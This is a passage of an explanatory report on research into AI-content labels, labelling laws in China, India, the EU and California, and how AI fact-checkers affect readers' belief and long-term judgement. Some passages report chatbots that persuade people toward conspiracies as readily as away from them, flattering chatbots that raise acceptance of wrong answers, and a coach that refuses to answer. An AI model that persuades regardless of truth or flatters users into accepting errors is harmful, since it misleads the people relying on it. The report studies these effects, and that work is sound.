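|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | October 2023 | −0.14 |
| False | October 2023 | −0.23 |
| Manipulated | October 2023 | −0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.28 |
| Generated with AI, and could mislead | December 2023 | −0.34 |

These effects are small. A fall of 0.14 would move an average person to about the 44th percentile of belief among people who saw no label, and a fall of 0.34 to about the 37th. Labels that only mentioned AI also did little to change whether people said they would share or like the post. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a false picture therefore has to tell users that it is misleading, which requires someone to check the claim.

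In a German experiment with 877 Instagram users in April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect*) found no difference in effect between the labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading". The labels lowered belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations, respectively. But the small print under the "Misleading" label also mentioned that AI had generated the media, so the two labels overlapped.

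In an experiment summarised in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), readers responded better to a generated news image when the outlet said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave a disclaimer without a reason. They still trusted the outlet less than when it used photographs.

### True claims with AI pictures, and fakes without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues used only false posts, so their experiments did not test how labels affect responses to true ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used both. They showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the European Union. Each person saw six posts for every combination of a true or false claim with a real photograph or an AI image. One group saw no labels, one saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the remaining group saw posts of which a third were mislabelled.

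People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they were not. But people who saw labels also believed fewer of the true claims with AI images, and more of the false claims with real photographs. They seem to have treated "AI-generated" as "false" and the absence of a label as "true". This is over-reliance, because the label was correct about the image but had no bearing on the claim. People kept relying on the labels for AI images even when a third of those labels were wrong.

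Overall, discernment fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41 on a scale where 0 means that a person cannot tell true from false. The difference was barely statistically significant, so a safer conclusion is that the labels produced no general improvement. Even so, three-quarters of participants wanted to see such labels on real platforms.

The extra trust in unlabelled posts resembles an earlier finding about fact-checking. In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when fact-checkers' warnings appeared on some false headlines, people believed the headlines without warnings a little more, as if someone had checked those too. They called this the implied truth effect. In their first experiment it was about a third as large as the effect of the warnings.

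Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether labelling some AI images changes how authentic people think unlabelled images are. Participants saw 12 posts, six with AI images and six with news photographs. In the groups with labels, three of the six AI images had one. Participants rated authenticity from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09, while seeing labels on other images raised the rating of unlabelled images by 0.019. Most of this increase was for the news photographs, where it is desirable because they were genuine. For unlabelled AI images the increase was 0.011, too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

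These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fakes a platform has to label before the labels do more good than harm. If it labels a share p of its fakes, the average change in how authentic all its fakes seem is

−0.091 × p + 0.019 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 17%, or 11% with the lower figure of 0.011 for AI images. Above that share, labels reduce belief in fakes on balance. In March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest were far above it, while Instagram, at 14%, was close to the point where labels make no net difference. A real feed would probably contain fewer labels than the experiment's three in 12 posts, which might weaken the effect on unlabelled pictures. People who see an unlabelled fake are worse off whatever the average effect.

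Other experiments differ on how large these side effects are. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with a total of 11,044 people. Labels lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true, and labelling only some of the AI images made the rest seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found that people learned from labels how an image was made, but the labels didn't change whether they thought it was true. The labels also had close to zero effect on how people judged later, unlabelled AI images, apparently because people took a missing label as a good sign but had also become more suspicious in general after seeing labels, and the two reactions cancelled out.

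Studies of labels on text are no more consistent. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a label made a representative sample of British adults rate an article as less accurate. But The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which labels made false science posts seem more credible and correct ones less credible. Across this research, the most reliable finding is the modest warning effect of labels on AI images.

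People doubt real photographs even when the photographs carry no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many mistook the real photograph for an AI image. Thinking that a picture was AI-made reduced demand for the outlet's newsletter and its perceived quality by about ten percentage points, even when the picture was authentic.

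Labels that confirm genuine material might help with this. When Pennycook and colleagues added "verified" labels to true headlines, the extra trust in unchecked headlines disappeared. YouTube now shows "Captured with a camera" on videos whose C2PA data confirms that they were. Few files carry this data yet, and a genuine video from a witness whose phone doesn't add it could look suspicious by comparison.

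### What the law requires

By December 2026, China, India, the European Union and California all had labelling rules in force, but the rules apply to different parties. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* and India's amended Information Technology Rules put duties on both platforms and the makers of generators. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers makers and professional users. The California AI Transparency Act covers large generators and will cover platforms from 2027.

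| | Companies that make generators | Platforms | People who post | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the metadata | Look for hidden labels and AI traces, and label the post | Declare AI-made content | 1 September 2025 |
| India | Add a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | Large ones ask uploaders for a declaration, check it and label the post | Declare AI-made content on large platforms | 20 February 2026 |
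| EU | Mark output so that software can detect it | No duty under Article 50 | Disclose deepfakes, if using AI professionally | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Add hidden data, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector | Large ones must show provenance data from 1 January 2027 | No duty | 2 August 2026 |

The EU gave makers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to make their output detectable, while newer systems had to comply from August. The AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

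A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can meet these duties. Indicator counted 82 signatories to the part on marking, who also agreed to build a detector. Google signed in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). OpenAI supports the code but asked for flexibility in applying it, because metadata can disappear, watermarks can degrade and labels help only where people see them.

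The Act requires whoever uses the AI system, called the deployer, to disclose deepfakes. It defines a deepfake as an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A less intrusive notice is enough for obvious satire and art. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) argues that the sparkle icon many products use to signal AI is not enough.

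California's law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and sound. The hidden data must name the company, the system and the time of creation, and it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. A watermark that its developer's own detector missed in 55% of cropped images would be hard to describe that way. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users when a file contains provenance data showing that AI made it, and they may not knowingly remove that data. These platform rules address the failure that Indicator's audits measured most directly.

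China's rules come closest to dealing with missing labels. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell users that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated. If the platform only detects traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected. These distinctions give users some idea of how strong the evidence is, but the "suspected" label depends on detectors that can miss AI-generated content and flag genuine photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that China also penalises people who remove labels or mark human-made content as AI-generated.

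The man with the picture of the collapsed bridge would have different duties in the EU and China. In the EU, OpenAI has to mark the picture, but he does not have to disclose that it is AI-made, because he is a private person posting for his own amusement. Article 50 does not require Instagram to show the mark. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate, and lists labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. In China, he would have to declare that the picture is AI-made, and the platform would have to check for a mark even if he didn't declare it. If he made the picture with a free model on his own computer, it might have no mark.

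## What AI fact-checks do to readers' judgement

A chatbot's fact-check gives readers a verdict on a claim, with reasons, so it can do more good and more harm than an "AI-generated" label, which shows only how a picture was made. Later research has tried to extend or overturn the experiment that DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They used ChatGPT 3.5 in March 2023. That model is long outdated, as DeVerna acknowledged in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, so its error rate is no guide to today's chatbots, but the way readers reacted to its right, wrong and unsure answers is still informative.

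### Forty headlines and ChatGPT 3.5

The researchers showed 2,159 American adults the same 40 political news stories, each with a headline and a picture. The stories were split evenly between true and false, and between those favouring Democrats and those favouring Republicans. The researchers asked one group whether they believed each headline and another whether they would share it, because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

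For each headline, the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the claim was likely to be true and saved its answer. One group saw these answers under the headlines, a second could reveal them by clicking a button, and a control group saw only the headlines. A fourth group read fact-checks that people had written. ChatGPT's verdicts were as follows:

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
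| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, but it also labelled 20% of the true ones as false and gave unsure answers on another 65%. The true headlines were more recent, so its training text probably contained less about them, and it could not search the web. When it lacked information about an event, it often said so and added that the event was possible.

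Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, was 4.5 points lower among people who saw these answers than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 0.3 points lower among people who had the button.

The only statistically significant changes in belief were both for the worse. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The first group is a fifth of the true headlines and the second is a tenth of the false ones, so their effect on discernment was

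(4/20 × 12.75) + (2/20 × 9.12) = 2.55 + 0.91 = 3.46 points

Six of the 40 headlines therefore account for about three-quarters of the fall. The 18 correct "false" verdicts had no significant effect on belief, so they did not offset the fall.

The human fact-checks help to explain why. They raised discernment by 18 points, 15.6 of which came from greater belief in true headlines. Belief in false headlines fell by only about 2 points on average, even when a fact-check plainly labelled the headline false. Readers mainly needed help recognising true news, but ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines.

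This comparison does not show that people trust human checkers more than AI. The human fact-checks were always right and opened with a clear verdict. Readers knew that ChatGPT had written the AI fact-checks but were not told who had written the human ones. The researchers also recruited the group that saw the human fact-checks a year later, at reviewers' request.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a few. Among false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, people who opened the answer were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than people who did not. The answers probably did not cause this difference, since people may have clicked mostly on headlines they already found believable. But many people who opened the answers evidently read a correct verdict and still believed the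 headline.

### Better chatbots and longer conversations

The politically slanted chatbots in the experiment by He and colleagues, described earlier, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the live web. Each answer opened with a verdict and was supposed to cite at least three sources. Participants could ask as many questions as they liked. The chatbots recognised 80% to 91% of the true headlines, compared with 15% for ChatGPT 3.5.

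Participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale, consulted a chatbot and rated the headline again. In the first study they used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, and in the second they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
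| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Calling a true headline false lowered trust in it about as much as calling it true raised trust, so the benefit shrinks quickly as errors increase. On the first study's figures, a chatbot that called 85% of true headlines true and the rest false would raise trust in them by an average of 0.65 points (0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96). At 66%, the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised true claims from PolitiFact, the gain would be only 0.29 points.

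An unsure answer can also change what readers believe. ChatGPT 3.5's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines, while the verdict "unverifiable" made them trust false headlines less. The wording may explain the difference, because "it is possible that" sounds like a cautious yes and "unverifiable" sounds like a warning. Designers who make a program answer "not enough information" whenever it is in doubt cannot assume that readers will suspend judgement.

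He and colleagues suggest that their results were better than those of DeVerna and colleagues because their chatbots were configured for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent and participants could hold a real conversation. It probably also helped that the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, which the chatbots had to cite where possible, so the answer was often already online. The study also had no separate group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot. This probably improved the results too, because some participants may have changed their ratings to match what they thought the researchers expected.

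Conversation can also change long-held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that talking with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the change lasted. But a 2026 study by Costello and others, cited by He and colleagues, found that language models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. A chatbot can therefore be persuasive whether or not it is right, and the company that writes its instructions has a large influence on how it uses that ability.

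Ordinary research with a chatbot seems to have milder effects. In the UK trials mentioned earlier, chatbots and search engines improved people's political knowledge equally (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). The 2,858 participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, then researched two of these subjects, chosen at random. The other two subjects showed how much ratings changed without research.

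In the first trial, which compared the tools, researching a subject widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that gain by 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. People were clearly faster with the chatbots, finishing in about 18 minutes instead of 20.

In a second trial, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe, compared with ordinary GPT-4o. But the sessions were short, and the 2024 chatbots lacked live search. A chatbot built to persuade may also be more persuasive than these were.

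### Prior beliefs and trust in the checker

People react differently to the same correction. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and an automated correction. In their first study, people's assumptions about the system's accuracy varied widely, and those whose existing views fitted the claim were more likely to go on believing it.

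In the second study, the researchers told people how accurate the system was. When the stated accuracy was 67%, close to what people expect of existing AI systems, prior views still affected how much people believed the claim after the correction. When it was 97%, prior views had less effect.

Readers who reason soundly can still disagree after seeing the same AI verdict. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, Ben thinks it is 50% likely, and a checker that is right 67% of the time calls it false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.33/0.67. Ann's odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so she should now think the claim is 66% likely to be true, and Ben should think it is 33% likely. If the checker were right 97% of the time, they should be at 11% and 3%. The gap between them is 33 points with the less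 accurate checker and 8 points with the more accurate one.

A company could therefore make its tool more persuasive by overstating its accuracy, but the tool's mistakes would become more persuasive too. Honestly reporting an accuracy of 67% will leave many false beliefs in place, which is the right outcome because readers should not treat a tool that is wrong a third of the time as conclusive.

People's beliefs about what machines are good at partly determine whether they trust an AI fact-checker more than a human one. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, told 291 American adults that either an AI or a person had flagged a piece of misinformation. They also varied whether the flag was based on evidence, on typical features of fake news, or on nothing that users could see. Trust depended on how strongly the display brought to mind the common beliefs that machines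 are more objective and precise than people and that they lack human judgement.

The evidence-based method was easier for people to understand than the feature-based one, but it also made them more likely to think that a machine lacks the judgement needed to check facts. Explaining the method well may therefore lower trust in the tool, which is good only if the tool deserves less trust.

In a 2025 experiment by Horne, cited by He and colleagues, people with little trust in news organisations responded more strongly to warning labels from an AI than to labels from other sources. Together with the Grok experiment described earlier, this suggests that low trust is unlikely to protect the public from an AI checker's errors.

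### Showing the evidence or explaining the answer

Readers over-rely on AI when they follow a wrong answer they could have caught. Whether they do also depends on what the screen shows besides the verdict, usually the evidence itself or an explanation written by the AI.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI verdict that was wrong for half of the claims. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open, on the same screen, the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. Two of the three groups also got an explanation, either of the verdict or of why the system was more or less certain.

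| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the system's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Overall, participants followed wrong verdicts 35.7% of the time, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but some participants found them confusing.

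Placing the documents on the same screen got people to read them. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, only 10–28% clicked links to outside pages. Explanations partly replaced reading the documents. Of the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% of the two groups that had them.

Every group had the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much the documents helped people resist a wrong verdict. The documents could also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

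Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the supporting material. They asked 162 people to judge an AI's answers to questions about three science news articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the whole article, a second had the three passages that a keyword search ranked highest, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the two above them.

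| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers that people accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

Accepting a right answer adds to both acceptance and accuracy, while accepting a wrong one adds only to acceptance. So if people catch a share w of the wrong answers, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2w − 1), where 0.3 is the share of answers that are wrong. For the explanations, accuracy was 0.808 and acceptance 0.865, a difference of −0.057, so w is about 0.40.

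The explanations made people faster but did not help them catch wrong answers, and people missed about three in five of these. The passages saved more than a quarter of the time, and people caught about as many errors as with the whole article but rejected more correct answers. When an answer drew on several parts of an article, people judged it more accurately with the whole article than with only an explanation.

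The difference in overall accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, because explanations also led people to accept nearly every correct answer. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, those given explanations would be more accurate overall than those given the whole article once fewer than about 18% of the AI's answers were wrong. A company that measures only average accuracy could conclude that explanations work, even though its users would miss most of the remaining errors.

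The test put explanations at a disadvantage in one respect, because Irons and colleagues instructed the language model to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. They also told participants that a different AI was checking the answers. A model told to argue both for and against an answer might do less harm. But people usually see AI explanations in the form tested here, as reasons for the answer they have just read.

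### Friendly chatbots and buttons for checking

A chatbot's conversational manner can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question and received a false answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. People found even absurd information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

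Liao and Sundar also tested ways to prompt a check. Some people saw a warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could go on, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. But all the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them doubt everything.

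In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult quiz questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. For half the group, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while the other half got the same information in a neutral tone. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

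When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.9 times. Warmth seemed to have a similar effect when the chatbot was right, so it may simply make people more likely to agree with the chatbot.

Access to web search did not solve the problem, because the decision to search depended on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 opened none. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the answer was wrong made no measurable difference to how much people checked. People who are already sceptical will therefore use an optional checking button most, while those most likely to accept a wrong answer will ignore it. A compulsory check would reach them, but it would also slow everyone down when the answer is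 right.

Participants who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary web pages did not. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions for which search results were confusing or contradictory. Participants also chose what to consult, so the result doesn't show that another AI is a better check than a good source.

### Judging first and comparing answers

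In all these designs, people see the AI's answer before they settle on an answer themselves. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an alternative in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets rather than running a new experiment. The datasets included medical diagnoses, deepfake videos and the headlines from DeVerna and colleagues. The tiebreaker method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. For deepfakes, the gain was 4.6 points.

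This invented example uses the measured reaction rates to show where the gain comes from. Suppose a person judges 70% of claims correctly, an AI judges 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The table covers 1,000 claims, each either true or false.

| Who is right at first | Claims | Right after AI advice | Right with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI | 240 | 82 | 170 |
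| Only the person | 140 | 112 | 66 |
| Neither | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 754 | 796 |

When the AI was right, people who had disagreed with it switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who had been right kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead the AI are often hard for people too.

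The tiebreaker method is therefore better on average but worse when the AI is wrong. Across the ten collections, it was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time (11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9)). ChatGPT 3.5 was right on about 52% of the headlines, counting "unsure" as wrong, and the estimated gain on those headlines was 3 points, with a plausible range from −4 to +10.

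In the invented example, the AI alone would have been right on 800 claims, slightly more than with either method. A newsroom might still want people involved, because it cannot know in advance how accurate the AI will be on a new rumour. The method also keeps the AI from influencing people's first judgement.

Berger and colleagues found that a second person was needed in 20–49% of cases, and in nearly half of the cases for the headlines. A fact-checking desk may have the staff for that, but someone checking a forwarded message at home usually has no second person to ask.

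## Whether checking with AI weakens people's own skill

Most of the experiments on readers' judgement lasted a single session. Someone who checks claims with a chatbot for months might get better at judging claims without it by picking up its methods, or get worse by losing practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this over a month in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. They cite a similar worry in medicine, where a 2025 observational study found that doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone.

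### A month of checking with a chatbot

The researchers, at the MIT Media Lab, recruited 105 American and British adults online. After 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, 67 remained. Each person did three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three parts:

1. The person judged alone whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. Two were real and two were AI-made.
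2. They discussed the same four items with an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and then judged them again.
3. They judged four new items alone.

Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But in the tests after the conversations, accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy on fakes dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed.

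Accounts differ on whether the fall was 15.3% or 15.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a percentage, while its results section gives percentage points. Points must be right, because the paper's statistical model estimates a fall of 7.7 points every two weeks, or 15.4 over four. If people had been right 70% of the time in week 0, a fall of 15.3 points would take them to 54.7%, close to guessing, while a fall of 15.3% would take them only to 59.3%.

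MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* gives the fall in points but says it was "compared to before the study started". The researchers actually compared the test at the end of the week 4 session with the test at the end of the first session, which people took after using the assistant. The article does not mention the tests at the start of each session, where scores changed less.

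| Test without AI | Change from week 0 to week 4 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the session | −6.8 points | −15.3 to +1.7 |
| At the end of the session | −15.3 points | about −24 to −7 |

(The second range follows from the test statistic in the paper.)

A lasting loss of skill should still be there two weeks later, at the start of the next session, so the tests given at the start of sessions are the better measure of it. Their results support the claim in the paper's title that the conversations built no lasting skill. They don't establish that people lost any skill, although they are also compatible with a loss of up to 15 points.

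Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, but the evidence is thin. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, and a rough calculation that treats the tests as independent puts the plausible range at −4 to +21.

### Other explanations for the decline

The study had no group that judged the same kinds of items over the month without AI. Participants may have become bored, especially by the end of a third 40-minute session. Accuracy on real items did not fall, as it would have if they had been guessing at random. But bored people who stopped looking for flaws in the pictures would mostly miss fakes, and so would people who had come to depend on the assistant.

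Each test also had just four items, so a person could score only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and a fall of 15.3 points amounts to about 0.6 of an item per person. All the items came from a pool of 49. The statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between items, so a harder set of pictures in week 4 would look like a loss of skill.

The assistant's instructions did little to help people learn. The researchers told GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade" users of the correct answer, and told it that users could not look anything up or read its sources. In one conversation about a fabricated picture of the World Economic Forum, the participant asked who ran the forum and how rich he was. The assistant answered but never discussed the picture. The participant became more confident, correctly, that the item was fake, but learned nothing about how to spot other fakes.

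People also had good reason to rely on this assistant. Before the study, the researchers removed the 6 items out of 55 that it had judged wrongly. Participants' phrases of agreement rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month on the researchers' measure, which is a sensible response to an assistant that is nearly always right. The result may not carry over to current chatbots, because a stronger model than GPT-4o might be more persuasive or a better teacher.

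About a quarter of the participants (18 of 67) began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. MIT News reports that they felt this "even as their performance declined", but the paper gives the decline only for the whole sample. The researchers classed another 14 as becoming dependent. These groups are based on a reading of written comments and are not clear-cut. The paper quotes one participant's comment about having been "fairly passive" as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

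### Which conversations went with learning

Rani and colleagues had a language model label what the assistant did in each conversation, such as asking guiding questions or giving away the answer. They then calculated the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between each behaviour and accuracy on fakes.

Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy while the assistant was present (−0.18), but with higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29) and in the tests at the start of sessions (0.46). Giving away the answer immediately was associated with lower accuracy in the start-of-session tests (−0.31). Asking people how confident they were had the strongest negative association with accuracy afterwards (−0.42). MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* concludes that the problem is how people use AI, not simply that they use it.

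The correlations can't establish that the assistant's questions affected people's accuracy. The assistant chose its questions in response to what people wrote, so it may have asked more of them when a person was already reasoning well. The paper's percentages also imply that each correlation is based on only 48 cases. With 21 behaviours and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 correlations to test, and about three would look significant by chance. The paper reports nine significant correlations, so some are probably real, but nobody can tell which. A proper test would randomly assign people to different kinds of help.

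### One post, checked two ways

One false post from such a trial shows a real photograph of Amish people at a rally for Donald Trump. The caption says that over 200,000 Amish voters registered in Pennsylvania in 2024 to vote for him. The photograph was taken at a parade in Ohio in 2020.

A chatbot that gives answers would tell a user within seconds that a post has an old photograph with a new caption, perhaps with a link. The user would know not to share the post, but would have to ask again about the next one like it.

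A coaching chatbot would first ask the user what in the picture shows the place or year. It might then suggest a reverse image search, which finds earlier copies of a picture, and ask who published the oldest one. The user would find the 2020 report and work out that the caption was wrong. This takes several minutes, and the user may give up or reach the wrong conclusion, but they have practised a method that works on many other posts.

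Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether people retain a method of checking after a chatbot has led them through it. They showed miscaptioned photographs to about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. One group talked to a chatbot that asked about the picture, the evidence and the source in five steps and gave its verdict only at the end. A second group read a written explanation, a third received only links, and a control group saw no correction.

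The chatbot raised discernment the most, though only by about 0.1 standard deviations. The explanation and the links had no clear effect on discernment, but all three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false posts.

A week later, when people judged items without help, no group had kept an advantage over the control group. Relative to the control group, the chatbot group had lost 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and the other two groups had lost almost nothing. Jaidka and colleagues interpret this as a real decline specific to the chatbot. But the chatbot group had started about 0.07 points ahead, so it ended roughly level with the control group. This looks more like a benefit that wore off than damage. The loss was clearest in India, where it extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed, but there was no consistent pattern in the United States.

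Very few people said anything when the chatbot summed up, and most of those who did simply accepted the verdict, for example by saying "I will accept this as fact". Asking users questions doesn't guarantee that they do the reasoning. Jaidka and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a chatbot that demonstrates the whole procedure once and then leaves out more steps with each new claim, so that the user has to supply them.

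### Ready verdicts, guided checking and searching alone

In *Althea*, another team at the National University of Singapore (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared four groups drawn from 961 Americans. One group received a finished verdict with sources from an AI system. A second used the same system to explore the evidence, choosing for instance between examining the source and looking up earlier fact-checks. A third read unrelated news, and a fourth checked claims on their own. The team tested participants again ten days later without the system.

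| Group | Correct straight after | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished verdict | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Searching alone | 73.2% | – | 77.1% |

Both groups that had used AI did about as well on new claims as people who had only read the news, so one session with AI neither taught them to check claims nor made them worse at it. Guided exploration, which was supposed to teach this skill, worked no better than giving people a finished verdict.

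The result for people who searched alone is striking but less certain. The researchers added this group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 45.8% of its members returned for the second test, compared with 67.3% of the news group. Perhaps the weaker members dropped out. If people had returned at the same rate as in the news group, the extra people would have had to average about 28% to bring the group's score down to 61.4%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

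Other differences might explain the results. The instructions let people use any tools, so some may have asked a chatbot, and some may have looked up the new claims during the second test. A gain of nearly 16 points from one short session would also be surprising, because an hour of media literacy training in India produced no measurable improvement, according to research cited by Jaidka and colleagues. Churina and colleagues cite research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false stories.

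Their explanation is that people remember better what they have worked out themselves, even if they are less accurate at first. Working things out also makes the task less pleasant. Participants rated the search group's second session 3.5 out of 5 on average, while every other session averaged at least 4.4.

Both trials involved a single session, so neither can rule out a loss of skill that takes weeks to appear. The MIT study lasted long enough but had no comparison group.

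### A coach that refuses to answer

A chatbot that teaches people to check information can also get in the way of that checking. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues randomly assigned 261 people to one of three search pages and asked them a yes-or-no health question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One page showed ordinary search results. The second added an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. The third had the same wrong summary and a chatbot that taught lateral reading but refused to answer the question.

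| | Search results only | Wrong summary | Wrong summary and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary lowered accuracy by almost 23 points. People who also had the coach did 9 points better than those who had only the summary, but each group had fewer than 100 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

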